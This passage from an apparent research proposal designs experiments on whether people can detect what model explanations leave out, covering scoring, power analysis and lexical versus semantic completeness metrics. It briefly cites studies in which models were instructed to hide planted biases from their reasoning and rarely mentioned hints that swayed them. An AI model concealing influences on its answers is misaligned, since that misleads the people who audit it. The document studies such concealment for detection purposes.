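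Finally, participants predict the classifier's label for a few unseen texts, some involving the omitted factor, to test whether they can use what they found. A small extra group should make the same predictions without any rationale, to check whether an incomplete rationale is worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that, in a study with 1,150 participants, uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting image classifiers' outputs.

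### One participant and the missing Friday

Suppose Ana, a participant, is in the probing group. She sees the short review, a positive prediction with a probability of 0.62, and the literal rationale that omits "Friday". The rationale makes sense to her, and she answers with 75% confidence that nothing is missing. She then edits the review, starting from the original each time.

| Ana's edit | Probability of "positive" |
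|---|---|
| "Generous" becomes "Small" | 0.38 |
| "slow" becomes "prompt" | 0.82 |
| "portions" becomes "helpings" | 0.62 |
| "Generous" becomes "Huge" | 0.38 |
| "service" becomes "the waiter" | 0.62 |
| "on Friday" becomes "last week" | 0.27 |
| "Friday" becomes "Saturday" | 0.27 |
| "Generous" becomes "Small" and "slow" becomes "prompt" | 0.62 |

Her first two edits confirm what she learned from the rationale. The fourth result is odd, since huge portions should please a customer as much as generous ones, but it only shows that the classifier doesn't treat the two words as synonyms. The sixth edit produces a large drop that the rationale can't explain. She uses the seventh to check whether any day would work as well. The last edit shows that the label stays positive without the generous portions if she also removes the complaint about slow service.

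Ana now answers with 95% confidence that something is missing, and she identifies it as the day of the week. She predicts that "Small portions on Friday" will be positive and "Small portions on Monday" negative. Both predictions are correct, since the model's probabilities of a positive label are 0.62 and 0.27.

Another participant, Ben, could use all eight edits on "generous" and "slow". Each would change the probability in the direction the rationale implies, and his confidence that nothing is missing might rise from 75% to 90%. The edit log would show that he never changed the day. Someone who changes the day, sees the drop and still calls the rationale complete makes a different error, so the experimenters should report the two errors separately.

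### Scoring detection

The percentage of omissions that people detect is not enough, because anyone can detect them all by answering yes every time. The experimenters also need the percentage of complete rationales that people wrongly call incomplete. With *H* for the proportion of omissions detected and *F* for the proportion of false alarms, the standard measure of sensitivity is:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

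The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, 0.52 for 70% and −0.52 for 30%. A d′ of 0 means people cannot tell complete rationales from incomplete ones.

| Omissions detected | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 1.05 |
| 55% | 45% | 0.25 |
| 85% | 50% | 1.04 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 |

The people in the third row detect more omissions than those in the first because they answer yes more readily, but they are no better at telling the two kinds of rationale apart. If probing moved a group from the second row to the first, people would have become better at detecting omissions, whereas a move from the second row to the last would mean they had only become more suspicious.

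A stricter score would count an omission as detected only if the participant also named it correctly. If participants answered yes for 70 of 100 omissions but correctly named only 50, the study should report both figures.

### Earlier attempts to find hidden cues

Research on spurious cues shows why false alarms matter. In a user study by Adebayo and colleagues, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use. Some of the classifiers relied on a planted signal, and the researchers told only one of two groups that there might be such signals. Participants saw either no explanation or one of three kinds, including TCAV, which scores how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses to test.

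Adebayo and colleagues found that participants who did not know about the signals never conclusively rejected the defective classifiers, whatever explanation they saw. Among participants who did know, only those using TCAV rejected the classifiers. The researchers conclude that such explanations help people only when they know what to look for.

TCAV users who had not been warned gave the normal classifier a median rating of 4 and the defective one a median of 3. Users who had been warned gave them medians of 3 and 2. The gap was one point in both groups, so the warning may have made people stricter towards every classifier without helping them recognise the defective one. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show whether it helped, which is one reason to prefer yes-or-no judgements about equal numbers of complete and incomplete rationales.

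The same paper gives a reason for the experimenters to write the rationales themselves. The image-highlighting methods it tested tended to highlight the planted signal even when the classifier ignored it. A rationale based on those highlights could mention a factor that had no effect on the prediction, and participants who noticed that error might call the rationale incomplete.

In reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) measured how much information explanations contain about a spurious signal when nobody has said what the signal is, and found a significant amount. If that is right, people fail to use information that the explanations contain. The proposed study could have the same problem, since a participant may see the decisive edit but misread it. To check for this, the experimenters could train simulated participants like those Chen and colleagues used, give them each review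 with its rationale and eight edits, and compare how often they and the human participants detect the omission.

### How many judgements the study needs

Suppose that half of the rationales are complete. Detecting 70% of omissions with 30% false alarms then means being right 70% of the time, and 55% with 45% means being right 55% of the time. If probers reach the first level and readers the second, how many judgements would show that the difference is not due to chance? For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), the number per group is:

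n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.70, p₂ is 0.55 and p̄ is their average, 0.625. The result is about 162.3 judgements per group.

This assumes that every judgement is independent, as if each came from a different person. But one person's judgements resemble each other, because some people are more careful than others. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of all the variation that comes from differences between people. With *m* judgements per person, the required number grows by a factor of:

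1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 judgements per person and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the study needs about 317 judgements per group, which 16 people can provide. At four minutes per review, each person would need 80 minutes, slightly less than the 90-minute sessions in the hotel-review study.

Sixteen people per group is too few, however, because the benefit of probing also varies between reviews. Probing may help a lot when the missing factor is a weekday and very little when it is a word that few people would think to change. Suppose the benefit averages 15 points, with a standard deviation of 20 points across reviews. If everyone judges the same 20 reviews, the choice of reviews alone adds a standard error of 4.5 points, which recruiting more people would not reduce. The chance of detecting the difference then falls from 80% to about 58%. Using 80 reviews, with each person judging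 a different 20, raises it to about 74%, and increasing each group to 19 people would bring it back to 80%.

The analysis has to account for both kinds of variation. A mixed-effects model does this by estimating the average effects together with how much people and reviews vary around them. A suitable one is:

P(yes) = Φ(β₀ + β₁ × omission + β₂ × probing + β₃ × omission × probing + person + review)

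Φ, the inverse of *z*, turns a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. "Omission" is 1 if the rationale leaves something out and 0 otherwise, and "probing" is 1 for the group that can edit. With this coding, β₁ is the readers' d′ and β₃ is the probers' d′ minus the readers'. With the illustrative figures, β₃ would be about 0.80 before allowing for differences between people and reviews. A fuller version would also let the effects of an omission and of probing vary from review to review.

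Arora and colleagues used a simpler model. They divided participants into five cohorts and gave each cohort different test reviews, so that the results would not depend on a few texts. Their model included a term for the cohort but none for the individual participant. Because each participant judged ten test reviews, the reported intervals may be too narrow.

These figures are for one comparison. To test whether paraphrasing changes the benefit of probing by 15 points, the study would need about four times as many judgements.

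### What could go wrong

Participants may make edits that no customer would write, such as "Friday Friday Friday", and a neural classifier's response to such text is little evidence of what drove its prediction on the original review. The instructions should require ordinary sentences, and the software should limit each edit to one or two replaced phrases. Arora and colleagues rejected submissions that changed too much of the text and then inspected the rest by hand. Automated edits can also change more than intended. When Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model create pairs of applications that should differ in one attribute, a quality check removed 42% of the candidate attributes, mainly because the changes had altered something else.

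Asking participants whether a rationale omits something will make them suspect that it does. The researchers should therefore tell them that half of the rationales are complete, and pay the same bonus for recognising a complete rationale as for detecting an omission. The false-alarm rate will show how much suspicion remains.

Eight edits may still be too few for longer reviews. A pilot could randomly assign people 4, 8 or 16 edits to find the point where extra edits stop helping. The edit log can also be used to check whether each person changed the missing factor. If people detect 90% of omissions after changing it but only 40% otherwise, their difficulty is deciding what to try, and more edits or better suggestions should help.

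Some participants will guess the answers from what they already know. A person who thinks restaurants are livelier on Fridays might suspect the day without probing the classifier. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) recommends running a pilot without explanations to see how much explanations could add. It reanalysed a study of people classifying the sentiment of texts and found that most of the explanations offered little beyond what participants could already do, which a pilot would have predicted. In the proposed study, experimenters could show people only the reviews, ask which words matter to the classifier, and drop the planted words that many people guess.

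Online participants may also ask a chatbot for help. A chatbot given only the review and the rationale has no more information about the classifier than a reader does, but it could suggest good edits or plausible missing factors. The experimenters can supervise some sessions, record when participants leave the page or paste text, and ask them afterwards whether they used a chatbot, with no loss of pay for admitting it. They should also include a few chatbots as participants. If the chatbots' d′ as readers is close to 0, chatbot help can't explain a high score in the reading group.

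The most serious objection is that planted factors are simpler than real ones. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools for reading a language model's internal activity, all of which had previously helped uncover behaviours that researchers had planted by further training. On behaviours that had arisen naturally, none of the tools improved predictions of how the model would respond to an edited prompt. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours leave unusual traces that appear nowhere in the prompt, while the cause of a natural behaviour is usually an ordinary feature of the prompt. Participants could likewise learn to spot a weekday that should not affect a review, and still miss a real influence that looks ordinary.

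Experimenters can reduce this gap but not close it. Bastings and colleagues planted three types of cue: a single word, a word that counts only when another word is present, and two words whose order determines the label. The second and third types should be harder to discover with single edits. Properties of the whole text, such as its length or formality, may be harder still. In the image study, when researchers knew what to test for, the methods could reveal a visible tag but did poorly with a blurred background. If people detect most single words but few of the other cues, researchers should not use the single-word results to estimate how people would do with a real model.

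### Language models whose factors are only partly known

With a large language model, the experimenters can't write a rationale that is certain to be complete, so they can't tell whether a participant who answers yes has raised a false alarm or found a real influence that nobody had listed. They can solve this by testing the influences participants name. If someone claims that a phrase in the prompt changed the answer, the experimenters change the phrase, run the model many times and compare the results. A confirmed claim counts as a discovery and goes on the list for later participants. The share of claims that fail the test replaces the false-alarm rate.

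Karvonen and colleagues do this with an automated investigator. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the output range of a short function in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30. An investigation involves 5 to 15 such experiments and costs about one or two dollars. The investigator also writes an explanation of each behaviour, but Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of these explanations are probably partly wrong or miss important influences. They use only the measured effects of the edits as correct answers, and a study with human participants should do the same.

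The experimenters would still want a partial list of factors to start with. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes a method that could supply one. It finds the concepts in a question that most affect a model's answer and checks whether the model's explanation mentions them. The experimenters could also plant a factor through the model's instructions. To validate their own method, Arcuschin and colleagues told a model to favour or penalise certain attributes and keep this out of its reasoning, and the method detected 85% of these secret biases. An advantage of planting factors this way is that the model writes the incomplete rationale itself. The method's detection rate also gives a baseline for people's scores.

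Hints in the question are a third source. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models in more than 9,000 cases and found that they almost never mentioned planted hints unprompted. Forcing them to report hints made them report some that did not exist. The study should therefore collect rationales by asking models to explain their answers, without telling them to list influences.

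Misleading rationales are rarer when experimenters plant nothing. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that about 7% of explanations from leading models, and 15% of those from two small ones, led every model that read them to mispredict the explained model's behaviour. Experimenters would have to generate nearly 600 rationales from a leading model to collect 40 that mislead in this way.

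Small effects are the hardest to study this way. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a participant who sees one response per edit can't tell an influence from chance. The interface would have to run each edit many times and show the percentages. Thirty responses are enough to reveal a change of 50 percentage points, but a change from 50% to 55% would take nearly 1,600 responses to each version. The unmentioned influences that Arcuschin and colleagues found in hiring, lending and admissions moved acceptance rates by about 2 to 6 points. Participants couldn't discover effects that small by editing a single application, but they could still propose attributes to test, and the experimenters would then measure each one's effect across thousands of applications.

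## How human results would compare with lexical coverage

### Automatic and manual scores on science questions

*On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (Jansen, Smith and colleagues, 2021) provides the closest existing comparison between an automatic completeness score and human judgement. It studies programs that combine facts from a collection of about 9,000 to explain why the answer to a school science exam question is correct. Each question in the dataset has one reference explanation, with an average of six facts.

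Jansen and colleagues scored three programs on the same 50 questions, both automatically and manually. The automatic score was 1 if an explanation included every reference fact that science teachers had rated as important, and 0 otherwise. For the manual score, a person decided whether the facts led from the question to the answer without significant gaps. All three programs gave explanations about eight facts long, so none gained an advantage from including more facts.

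| Program | Automatic completeness | Manual completeness |
|---|---|---|
| T5, which writes the facts out as text | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| TFR-BERT, which ranks the facts and takes the top eight | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| A program that fills in templates for common kinds of explanation | 0.21 | 0.44 |

The manual scores are at least twice as high as the automatic ones. The template program's automatic completeness score was also twice T5's, while their manual scores were equal. With only 50 questions, the programs' true manual scores could still differ by nearly 20 points. But the automatic gap was even wider on the full set of questions (0.20 against 0.36), and the manual scores show no such gap.

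One of the paper's authors made the manual judgements, and a science teacher agreed with them on 89% of the explanations. About half of the explanations were complete, so two people judging at random would agree about half the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, 89% is roughly 0.78. That is good agreement, but the author suspected that the automatic scores were too low and so was not a neutral judge.

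The automatic scores are low mainly because a question can have many complete explanations. For example, one question is what generates waves that can travel through a vacuum, and the answer is a light bulb. The template program's explanation was that a light bulb generates visible light, that light is a kind of wave and that electromagnetic waves can travel through a vacuum. This was rated complete by hand, although it contained only half of the important reference facts. Across the dataset, the teachers found about 18 relevant facts per question that were not in the reference explanation.

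These results concern whether a set of facts supports a correct answer, not what drove a model's prediction. T5 was even given the correct answer along with the question. There may be several good arguments for the light bulb, but if "Friday" changed a review's label, a rationale that omits it is incomplete, whatever other good reasons it gives. A metric like RACE should therefore be less prone to reject valid alternatives when it scores rationales, if its list of factors is right. It would still reject a rationale that gives the right factors in different words.

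### One hundred rationales

The size of that problem depends on how often rationales paraphrase. Suppose the proposed study has 100 rationales, half of them complete, with half of each kind in the review's own words and half paraphrased. Suppose also that the program has the correct list of factors and accepts a rationale as complete only if it finds every listed word. For rationales like those for the short restaurant review, the results would be:

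| Rationales | Number | Listed words found | Program's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, in the review's words | 25 | 3 of 3 | complete |
| Complete, paraphrased | 25 | 0 of 3 | incomplete |
| "Friday" omitted, in the review's words | 25 | 2 of 3 | incomplete |
| "Friday" omitted, paraphrased | 25 | 0 of 3 | incomplete |

The program accepts 25 of the 50 complete rationales and rejects all 50 incomplete ones, so it is right 75% of the time, slightly more than the 70% assumed for participants who can edit the review. But if the participants' mistakes are unrelated to the wording, they would agree with the program on only 60 of the 100 rationales, and chance alone would produce agreement on 50.

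Half of the correct rejections are also accidental. The program rejects the 25 incomplete paraphrases because it recognises none of their words, and it would have rejected them even if they had mentioned the day.

The 75% accuracy depends on how many of the rationales are paraphrased and how many are complete. If 80% were paraphrased, accuracy would fall to 60%. If 90 of the 100 were complete and half were paraphrased, accuracy would be 55%, and in that second case a program that labeled every rationale complete would be right 90% of the time. An accuracy figure from a balanced study therefore can't be applied directly to the rationales that a real model writes.

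RACE reports the share of words found in the rationale, but this doesn't solve the problem. A complete paraphrase still scores lower than a rationale that repeats "generous" and "slow" but omits "Friday".

So far, the program has never accepted an incomplete rationale. Suppose we add 20 rationales like this one: "The generous portions counted in favour and the slow service counted against. That it was a Friday made no difference." The program finds all three words and accepts all 20. It now accepts 45 rationales, 20 of which are wrong, and its accuracy over the 120 falls to 62.5%.

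Siegel and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their tests with inserted words, where a rationale gets credit for a word even if it calls that word irrelevant. They tried using language models to recognise such cases, but early results suggested that this was not straightforward and could introduce other errors. They also note in their 2024 paper that an illogical explanation would not be penalised as long as it contained the right words. A program could also mistake "the reviewer sounds like a generous person" for a mention of the portions.

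How much paraphrases and denials matter will depend on how often they appear in real rationales. Before comparing coverage with human judgements, the experimenters could read a few hundred rationales from the model they plan to study and count both.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Suppose participants call a rationale complete but its coverage is low. The program may have missed a paraphrase, the reference model may have listed a word with no influence, or the participants may have overlooked an omission. With an ordinary language model, these cases look alike, because nobody knows for certain what drove the prediction. With planted factors and tests of every word, the experimenters can check who was right. In each of these examples, participants have called a rationale for the short review complete:

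| Rationale | Coverage | What the tests show | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The large helpings and the end-of-week visit counted in favour, and the long wait counted against." | 0 of 3 | it includes every factor | the matching |
| "'Generous' and 'Friday' counted in favour, and 'slow' counted against." | 3 of 5 | it includes every factor, and two listed words have no effect | the word list |
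| "The generous portions counted in favour of a positive label, and the slow service counted against." | 2 of 3 | it omits "Friday" | the human judgement |

The second rationale scores 3 out of 5 because Patil always takes the five most influential words or phrases. The short review has only five words that carry information, so unless two-word phrases displaced some of them, the list would have to include "portions" and "service", which have no effect on the classifier. A fixed number of words can therefore lower the score of a complete rationale even when the reference model ranks the words correctly.

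To measure how much each cause contributes, the experimenters could score every rationale in four ways, with either the program or a trained person checking it for mentions of either the reference model's words or the tested factors. The matching is at fault if the person's scores are more accurate than the program's with the same list, and the list is at fault if the same person's scores are more accurate with the tested factors than with the reference model's words. The study's participants should not do this checking, because they have to judge completeness without a list.

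Planted factors make the reference model look better than it is. The reference model learns from the same training data as the classifier, so a weekday planted in that data will probably get a large weight in both. A fair test needs cases in which the two models rely on different features of the text. The twin classifier that ignores "Friday" would provide one, as would a label that depends on the order of two separated words.

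With a large language model, the experimenters also have to confirm that each planted factor affected the prediction in each case. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested how often hints made 12 models change their answers to the hinted option. Averaged across hint types, the rate ranged from 20.2% to 44.6% across the models and was 41.2% for DeepSeek-R1, the model in Patil's study. If the experimenters had listed every hint as a factor for DeepSeek-R1, more than half of the listed hints would not have produced the hinted answer. Rationales could then be penalised for correctly omitting hints that had no influence.

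### Comparing the scores item by item

The experimenters would have two numbers for each rationale, its lexical coverage and the share of participants who called it complete. They could compare the two with Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each number with its rank and measures how well the two sets of ranks agree. The correlation is 1 if both measures put the rationales in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

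Even if every participant judged all 100 rationales correctly, the correlation with coverage would be only 0.24. Adding the 20 denials would reduce it to 0.03. Among the 50 rationales in the review's own words, the correlation would be 1. Among the 50 paraphrases, coverage is always 0, so no correlation can be computed. The study should therefore report results separately for each type of wording, because the overall figure would make coverage look like a weak metric even for the rationales it ranks perfectly.

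A correlation of 0.24 from 100 rationales would also be imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.05 to 0.42. The interval would be wider if several rationales explained the same review. Siegel and colleagues resampled whole examples when calculating intervals for their own metrics, because different insertions into one example give related results.

Unreliable human scores also limit the correlation. Reliability is the share of the variation in the scores that reflects real differences between rationales, as opposed to noise. The highest correlation to expect is:

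maximum correlation = √(reliability of coverage × reliability of human scores)

The program gives the same text the same score every time, so the reliability of coverage is 1. If the reliability of the human scores is 0.55, close to the agreement in the joke study, the maximum is √0.55 = 0.74. An observed correlation of 0.45 would then correspond to about 0.61 with perfectly reliable human scores. (The formula comes from ordinary correlations and is only approximate for ranks.)

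Averaging scores from more raters raises the maximum correlation between human scores and lexical coverage. If one person's scores have a reliability of 0.55, the average of four people's scores has a reliability of 0.83, and the maximum correlation rises to 0.91. Averaging can't correct a mistake that all the raters make, so the experimenters should also correlate coverage with the known answers.

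Length can inflate the correlation between human results and lexical coverage. A longer rationale is more likely to contain any given word, and people may judge it more complete just because it is longer. Jansen and colleagues' automatic scores rose with length. When T5 produced 13 facts instead of 8, the average share of reference facts it included rose from 0.32 to 0.39, while the share of its facts that were relevant fell from 0.62 to 0.55. Combining all three programs gave the highest completeness score, 0.77, but the explanations had 30 facts, which is more than most readers would want.

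Partial correlation estimates how closely coverage and human scores agree among rationales of similar length. With *r* for the ordinary correlation, *c* for coverage, *h* for the human score and *l* for length:

r(c, h given l) = [r(c, h) − r(c, l) × r(h, l)] / √[(1 − r(c, l)²)(1 − r(h, l)²)]

Suppose coverage correlates at 0.40 with the human scores and 0.60 with length, and the human scores correlate at 0.50 with length. The partial correlation between coverage and the human scores, controlling for length, is 0.14, so most of the apparent agreement came from length. Controlling for length can also remove real agreement, because including another factor usually takes more words. A study of real rationales should therefore report both the raw and partial correlations. In the planted study, rationales for the same review have the same number of words, so length can't explain why one scores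 higher than another.

Matching averages can hide disagreement about individual items, as with ChatGPT's ratings of film-review rationales. Suppose two rationales have coverages of 1 and 0, while participants give them completeness scores of 0 and 1. Both averages are 0.5, even though the scores are opposite for each rationale. In Patil's results, coverage of supporting words was lower for film reviews than for encyclopaedia entries. People might also find rationales for film reviews less complete, perhaps because the reviews are long, even if their scores didn't match the coverage for any individual review.

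### Metrics that compare meanings

A program that recognised paraphrases would avoid many of the errors in the 100-rationale example. If it accepted 45 of the 50 complete rationales and 5 of the 50 incomplete ones, it would be right 90% of the time instead of 75%.

Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, tested three ways to find what a text leaves out. The study appeared in July 2026 in the Findings of the ACL, a publication of the Association for Computational Linguistics. In each method, a language model compares an answer with a set of source texts:

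- The entailment method breaks the answer and the sources into single statements, then checks whether any statement in the answer implies each relevant statement in the sources.
- The question-answering method writes questions about the texts, answers them separately from the answer and from each source, and compares the results.
- The direct method gives the language model everything in one prompt and asks it to list what the answer covers and what it misses.

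All three then calculate a score with the same form as lexical coverage, the number of covered statements divided by the total.

Dejl and colleagues ran each method with five language models on two datasets of conflicting texts. In one example, one passage claims that Microsoft Office 2013 works on Windows Server 2022, another claims that it doesn't, and the answer repeats only the first claim. A correct score for that answer must be strictly between 0 and 1. Averaged over both datasets, the best version of the direct method met such requirements 85% of the time, and the best version of question answering met them 81% of the time. The entailment method did worse with every language model, probably because it compares statements without their context.

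The researchers also checked 50 outputs of each method by hand, without knowing which method had produced them. They found 88% of the direct method's outputs fully correct, compared with 66% for question answering and 48% for entailment. Even a single duplicated statement made an output incorrect. The manual and automatic verdicts agreed in 81.3% of cases.

These results are promising for paraphrased rationales, but they don't show how much better the methods are than word matching, because Dejl and colleagues tested only their own metrics. With one of the language models, the direct method sometimes failed to match differently worded statements with the same meaning. Question answering did not have this problem, and its accuracy varied much less between language models, so it may be the safer choice for a completeness study even though its best score was lower.

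The entailment and question-answering methods would need one change before they could check a rationale, because they discard information that seems irrelevant to the user's question. If the question is whether a restaurant review is positive, a language model would probably discard the day of the week, but an auditor needs to find out if the day influenced the prediction and the rationale omitted it. The experimenters should skip the relevance filter and supply the tested factors, with an instruction to accept only claims that a factor influenced the prediction.

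The score also depends on how finely a method divides the information. Dejl and colleagues used the best versions of question answering and the direct method to score five language models' answers to 500 questions from a Reddit forum. Both methods ranked the same model highest, but its average score was 0.71 with question answering and 0.83 with the direct method, probably because question answering produced a longer list of facts. Completeness scores from different metrics therefore can't be compared.

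### What lexical coverage could still be used for

Whether lexical coverage remains useful would depend on where it fails:

| Result of the study | Use that would remain |
|---|---|
| Coverage is accurate for literal wording but not for paraphrases | selecting rationales for people to check |
| Many rationales name a factor only to deny it | finding words that a rationale doesn't contain |
| The reference model's list omits real factors | describing which predictive words a rationale repeats |
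| Averages agree with human scores but individual scores don't | tracking one model's average, with regular human checks |
| Coverage of tested factors is more accurate than the participants | replacing participants in tests with planted factors |

If paraphrasing is the only problem, the program could still save people some work. In the example with 100 rationales, they could accept the 25 in which the program found every word and read the other 75, without missing any of the 50 omissions. If denials were also common, they would have to read the accepted rationales too. With the 20 denials added, they would otherwise miss 20 of the 70 incomplete rationales. Extractive rationales avoid both problems because a set of highlighted words can't paraphrase or deny anything, so for them lexical coverage is as accurate as the list of words it checks for.

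Better matching can't correct a bad list. Researchers could still use coverage to study how models choose words for their rationales, but they should not call it completeness. They could also keep the matching program and replace the list with a tested one.

Agreement between averages would justify only limited use of lexical coverage. A developer who keeps the same model, prompt and type of text could investigate when average coverage suddenly falls. Comparing different models is riskier. In Jansen and colleagues' study, the automatic score was 34 points too low for T5 but 23 points too low for the template program, which is why their apparent difference disappeared. One model's rationales might similarly score lower than another's only because it paraphrases more.

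Participants may also be unable to tell complete rationales from incomplete ones, even after eight edits. A low correlation between their judgements and lexical coverage would then not be evidence against coverage. Coverage could be the better measure for the planted factors, particularly in rationales that repeat the review's words. The experimenters would know this only if they had compared both the judgements and coverage with the tested factors.
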